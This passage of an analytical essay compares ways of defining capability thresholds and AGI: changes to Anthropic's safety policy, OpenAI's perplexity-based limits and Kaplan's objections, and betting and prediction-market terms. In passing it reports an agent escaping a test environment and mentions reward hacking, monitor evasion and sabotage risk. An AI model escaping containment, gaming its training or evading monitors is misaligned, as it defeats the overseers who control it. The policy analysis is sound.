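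Under this approach, a company asks whether it can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, but someone must still decide how much doubt is acceptable. A cautious company could apply the safeguards to every future model, while a careless one could dismiss the same evidence. Wrongly treating a model as over the threshold is usually tolerable, however. A company that adds unnecessary protections against weapons misuse spends some money and annoys some legitimate users.

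This precautionary approach would be much harder to use in a commercial contract. If OpenAI could have stopped paying Microsoft whenever nobody could rule out AGI, any doubt about the definition would have favoured OpenAI, and a mistaken finding of AGI could have cost Microsoft billions. Precaution may also become expensive within the frameworks. For models that can fully automate AI research, Anthropic recommends protection against misuse by a company's own chief executive and against theft even by leading states, except those covered by a credible safety regime. Few companies would pay for such protection merely because they suspected that a model had this capability.

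### Thresholds that move

Critics say that developers change their safety commitments as their models get close to triggering them, and Anthropic's timing gives this criticism some support. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, the company narrowed the security standard for its stronger protections so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders in general. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its requirements just before they applied.

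Anthropic changed its research threshold more than once. In March 2025 it separated the ability to automate entry-level research work from the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. In February 2026, two weeks after reporting that it had trouble ruling out the first ability, it published version 3.0 of its policy. By July the policy referred to the company's "entire set" of researchers instead of a junior one, and the ability to replace an entry-level researcher no longer triggered anything by itself.

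The new policy also weakened the consequences of reaching a threshold. GovAI notes that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below a threshold or had the required protections. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally, though it can still choose to pause.

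Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, worried in Time magazine about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold with a promised pause was supposed to set off that alarm.

Anthropic replies that its early thresholds measured danger poorly. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company admitted that they were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In April 2026 it clarified that doubling referred to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity, which could double without doubling that pace. In May it revised the higher weapons threshold to track the threat more closely. On the pause, it argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

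This reply is partly convincing. A model that can do a junior researcher's tasks might be dangerous mainly because of its access, and the current policy has a threshold for that. It covers AI that people "highly" rely on, that has access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage with lasting consequences, even if its capacity for independent action is only "moderate". Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing, so this threshold may be easier to reach than the one it largely replaced.

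But the argument about competitors does not depend on measurement, and would justify dropping the promise to pause even if the thresholds had been perfect. The company could have corrected its definitions and kept the promise, so defending the new definitions does not address the complaint about the weaker consequences.

Anthropic publishes old versions of its safety framework and a list of amendments, so outside readers can at least see what changed. SB 53 now requires developers to explain material changes to the frameworks they publish under that law, but it does not require anyone else to approve the changes.

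### A shared limit based on perplexity

An obvious response to Anthropic's argument about competitors is for all the leading developers to accept the same limits. Altman and Brockman proposed this on 30 November 2026, writing that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. OpenAI treats this as a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict how far it gets ahead of people.

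The company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually followed.

An older model gives the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the model's perplexity, for which lower is better, is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. This is equivalent to choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A newer model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2. The product is 1/16, so its perplexity is the fourth root of 16, which is 2, the same as for guessing coin tosses.

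Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. With natural logarithms, the two models have losses of 1.04 and 0.69, which are close to real values. OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.

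That range may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one.

Perplexity has advantages as a trigger because it is a single number, saturates much later than benchmarks, and reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. Pachocki proposed that developers should not cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

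However, much of the trigger is still undefined. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They did report that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. The pause shows that the company can stop temporarily on its own, but not where it would want a permanent limit.

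Perplexity also doesn't measure models against people, so a loss of 0.70 doesn't show how far a model exceeds human ability. Developers would have to find out what models can do at each loss and then choose a threshold. It was hard to predict from earlier losses that models would produce new mathematics at 0.76.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three objections to a limit based on loss.

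His first objection is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it describes the model after pretraining but before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks. The table lists the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
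| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Developers who tracked only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

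Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the score through the way they train or test a model. A company trying to stay within a limit would want its loss to make its model seem less capable than it was. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. If a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, even though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but might struggle to decide whether an unusual training method was meant to manipulate the score.

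Scores can also differ without any manipulation, because developers divide text into tokens differently. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this problem. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could create such a set fairly easily.

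The third objection is about incentives. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get a high score in ways its developers did not intend. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could turn current pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could then develop better AI despite the limit. Companies would also keep finding better pretraining methods that they could not yet use, so they could advance very quickly if the limit ended.

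Pachocki had anticipated part of this. He listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his measure and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's first and third objections are therefore strongest against a limit on loss alone, which neither side recommends. Larsen and colleagues support even such a limit, if a reasonable third party applies it, because they think it would slow development and developers could improve it later.

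Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has already found the last of these hard to apply to its own models, even with full access to its staff and records. Kaplan also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

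## Bets and prediction markets that had to write down a test

People who bet on AI have to agree on a test of its capability before they put up money, while AI developers can keep arguing about how to measure it. Some of the bettors' terms are more detailed than anything Microsoft and OpenAI announced about their expert panel.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil wager

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. According to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard should the Turing test be*, Kapor thought human knowledge and culture were too broad for anyone to foresee when a machine might fool a judge. Kurzweil expected engineers to learn enough from the brain to build a machine that could. Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) assigns the $20,000 stake to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital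 rights group Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Turing never specified how long the conversation should last or how skilled the judges should be. The rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) fill some of these gaps. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with each of four candidates, one computer and three people, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer then has to pass two tests:

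- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

If the judges ranked the computer 2, 3 and 4, its median rank would be 3. It would then pass the second test if at least two of the people had median ranks of 3 or less.

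Even a computer that imitated a person perfectly would fail the ranking test about 44% of the time, as a real person would. The judges could not tell the candidates apart, so they would rank them at random. The computer has to finish in the top two of four to pass, which would be an even chance without ties. Ties raise the chance to about 56%.

A full session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many of them the computer must win, so whoever sets that number could decide the bet. Under the ranking test alone, a perfect imitation would have about an 18% chance of winning all three, a 59% chance of winning at least two and a 92% chance of winning at least one.

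A committee of three picks the judges and the human candidates for the test and writes the detailed procedure. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses someone with a "middle ground" position.

The two men can agree to change the general rules, but only if the rules prove inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent. They may need to change the rule that judges must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through an external computer. That rule was easy to satisfy in 2002, but read literally, it could now exclude anyone who uses a chatbot at work. A sensible committee would probably apply it only during the interviews.

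### A pass that Kurzweil rejected

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest in which 30 judges had five-minute typed conversations with people and machines. A program would pass if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, met that threshold, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Critics objected that the character's age and nationality helped excuse its odd answers, according to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014).

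Kurzweil refused to accept the result even though, as The Daily Dot pointed out, he would win his bet if a machine passed. His refusal is therefore good evidence that he sincerely disagreed. He put much of the blame on Turing's failure to specify rules and referred readers to the ones he and Kapor had written.

Both sides applied a written test based on Turing's 1950 paper. The Reading organisers took their figures from its prediction about five-minute conversations, whereas the wager allows each judge two hours per candidate. The short test was cheap to run and produced a clear result, but it was poor evidence of human-level intelligence. The longer test would be more convincing, but anyone who calls for a session before the final one in 2029 must find the money for it, and there is no public sign that anyone has done so.

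### Metaculus's tests for general AI

Metaculus is a forecasting site whose users mostly compete for accuracy rather than money. On one question, they predict when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known. To qualify, a single system has to pass four tests.

| Test | Requirement | Evidence from AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award that nobody ever won | GPT-4.5 passed as human in 73% of five-minute conversations in a 2025 experiment |
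| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 90% on a robust version | GPT-3 scored about 78% and GPT-4 87.5% on one such version, WinoGrande |
| SAT mathematics | 75th percentile, a score of 600 in 2016, from images of the exam pages | OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Still outstanding in February 2026, by one count |

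That count comes from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Read strictly, the question requires a single system, not three, though this may not matter much because newer models can usually do what older ones did. But GPT-3 scored well below 90% on WinoGrande, so Mollick was probably relying on an easier version of the Winograd test.

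The Turing test is more open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, calls it the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, meaning that judges try to expose the machine. Metaculus's administrators have said they expect reasonably well-informed judges. The judges in the 2025 experiment were students and paid online participants, so its result would not necessarily count.

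The Atari test might remain unmet only because nobody has run it. GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and may well be able to learn this one, but the question requires a particular game. So in September 2026 OpenAI had a model that had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, but no system had officially qualified as "weakly general". This is the opposite of the Goostman case, because here the written test may lag behind the ability it was meant to detect.

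Metaculus's second question, on general AI rather than "weakly general" AI, has stricter requirements. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on two benchmarks. One of these, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, and the system must score at least 75% in each. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked in 2024, so a system that knew all the virology might still fail because of mistakes in the answer key.

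A copy of the question's terms on Manifold, a play-money betting site, lists three ways to settle it: a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developer that its system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. Brockman's remark that "we're there" would not have been enough, because he was talking about AGI in general, not these tests.

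Manifold users have bet on whether Metaculus's test for AGI is strict enough. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the market's creator will decide whether the first system to pass the test deserves to be called AGI. Traders put the chance that it will not deserve the name at 76%. Only about seven people seem to have taken part, so the figure means little, but the market is a way to estimate basis risk, the gap between a trigger and what people care about.

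The answer to Manifold's question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among "industry experts". One user wanted to bet on the subject but rejected those terms because they considered such experts biased.

There is no public sign that Metaculus had settled either of its questions by early December 2026.

### Markets on an announcement

Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency, offer a simpler bet. Their OpenAI markets depend on what the company announces, not on what its models can do. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of about 12%.

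The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a record kept by the US derivatives regulator, lists a Kalshi contract called "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" The version shown to traders, reproduced in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, omits the word "claim" from the title. The contract still pays out only if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI", and OpenAI is the sole source for checking this. In April 2026 traders put the chance of an announcement at 15% before 2027 and 44% before 2030. Someone who read only the title could easily mistake those prices for a forecast of AGI itself.

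Kalshi's rules for a wider market, copied in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, are stricter about wording. A company must explicitly state that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count.

Polymarket's 2025 market would have paid out if OpenAI or an "official representative" announced that the company had created AGI. The primary source was information from OpenAI, but a "consensus of credible reporting" could also count. About 1,000 people traded $358,000 on it, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, and in late trades a "Yes" share cost a tenth of a cent. The market for 2026 stood at 12% in early June, after about $78,000 of trading, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*.

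Kalshi decides outcomes itself, and the terms of another of its AI contracts let it open a review before payment at its "sole discretion". On Polymarket, an approved user proposes an answer and posts a bond, which they lose if the answer proves wrong. Anyone can challenge the answer, normally within two hours, by posting a bond of their own. If the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer, and larger holdings carry more votes. Voters may have bet on the market themselves, much as the banks on ISDA's committees trade the contracts they rule on.

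This procedure does not make vague words easier to apply. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket market on a peace deal with Iran was stuck in a dispute, as Dina reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026). The parties had reached an interim agreement, but the market's rules required a "permanent" peace, and traders could not tell from the agreement's text whether the peace would last.

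### Brockman's remarks under the market rules

Brockman's remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra tested the announcement markets. There is no public sign that Kalshi or Polymarket paid out because of them or faced a formal dispute over them. It is unclear how much they moved prices.

"No" was the better answer under Kalshi's OpenAI rule, because Brockman had given only a personal opinion. "Welcome to the AGI era" would also fail the wider market's test, because it doesn't state that any company has achieved AGI.

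A "Yes" bettor would have had a better argument on Polymarket if the 2026 market kept the previous year's wording. As OpenAI's president, Brockman was plausibly an official representative. If enough reporters had written that OpenAI had announced AGI, the bettor could have cited a consensus of credible reporting, even though OpenAI had not.

People can still dispute whether a statement meets Kalshi's test, even with its list of accepted verbs. In March, Jensen Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI". "Achieved" is on the list, but "we" could mean Nvidia, the AI industry or humanity.

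### What each kind of market can show

An announcement market is easier to settle because someone can usually look up what a company said. But its price combines the chance that AGI arrives with the chance that the company says so, so traders with very different views about AGI can arrive at the same price. Suppose one trader thinks OpenAI has an 80% chance of reaching AGI before 2030, a 55% chance of announcing it if it does, and no chance of announcing it falsely. That trader's fair price is 44% (80% × 55%). A second trader gives AGI only a 20% chance, but is sure OpenAI would announce it and sees a 30% chance of an announcement if AGI doesn't arrive. That trader's fair price is also 44% (20% + 30% × 80%).

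A market on capability would distinguish between these two traders, but only if they accepted the test. Writing the test in advance helps show that nobody has changed it since, but doesn't end the argument. In September, the consultancy Forrester declared that Astra met the definition of AGI the firm had published 13 months earlier. The technology writer M. G. Siegler thought people would probably not look back on the launch as the moment AGI arrived, and doubted that there would be a single moment.

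Companies can borrow only some of the bettors' methods. The wager's method of appointing a committee would work just as well in a commercial contract. But OpenAI had no financial reason to fight over a market with $78,000 of trading, whereas Microsoft's returns under its contract could have reached $92 billion. The Iran dispute suggests that people will also fight over a single word in a market's rules when enough money is at stake.

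Most bettors also can't influence the outcome, but employees of AI companies may help write an announcement or know about it in advance. Kalshi bars people with material non-public information from its market on any company, and Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that companies are rushing to stop their staff from betting on confidential information. Under the AGI clause, by contrast, the company that could make the announcement also stood to gain from it.

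Bettors can also back out more easily than Microsoft could. If Kapor and Kurzweil called off their wager, a charity would lose a donation. A trader who no longer trusts a market's rules can sell before it closes, though perhaps at a loss. Microsoft had built products and data centres around its rights to OpenAI's models, so it would have had to renegotiate the contract to get rid of a badly drafted definition.
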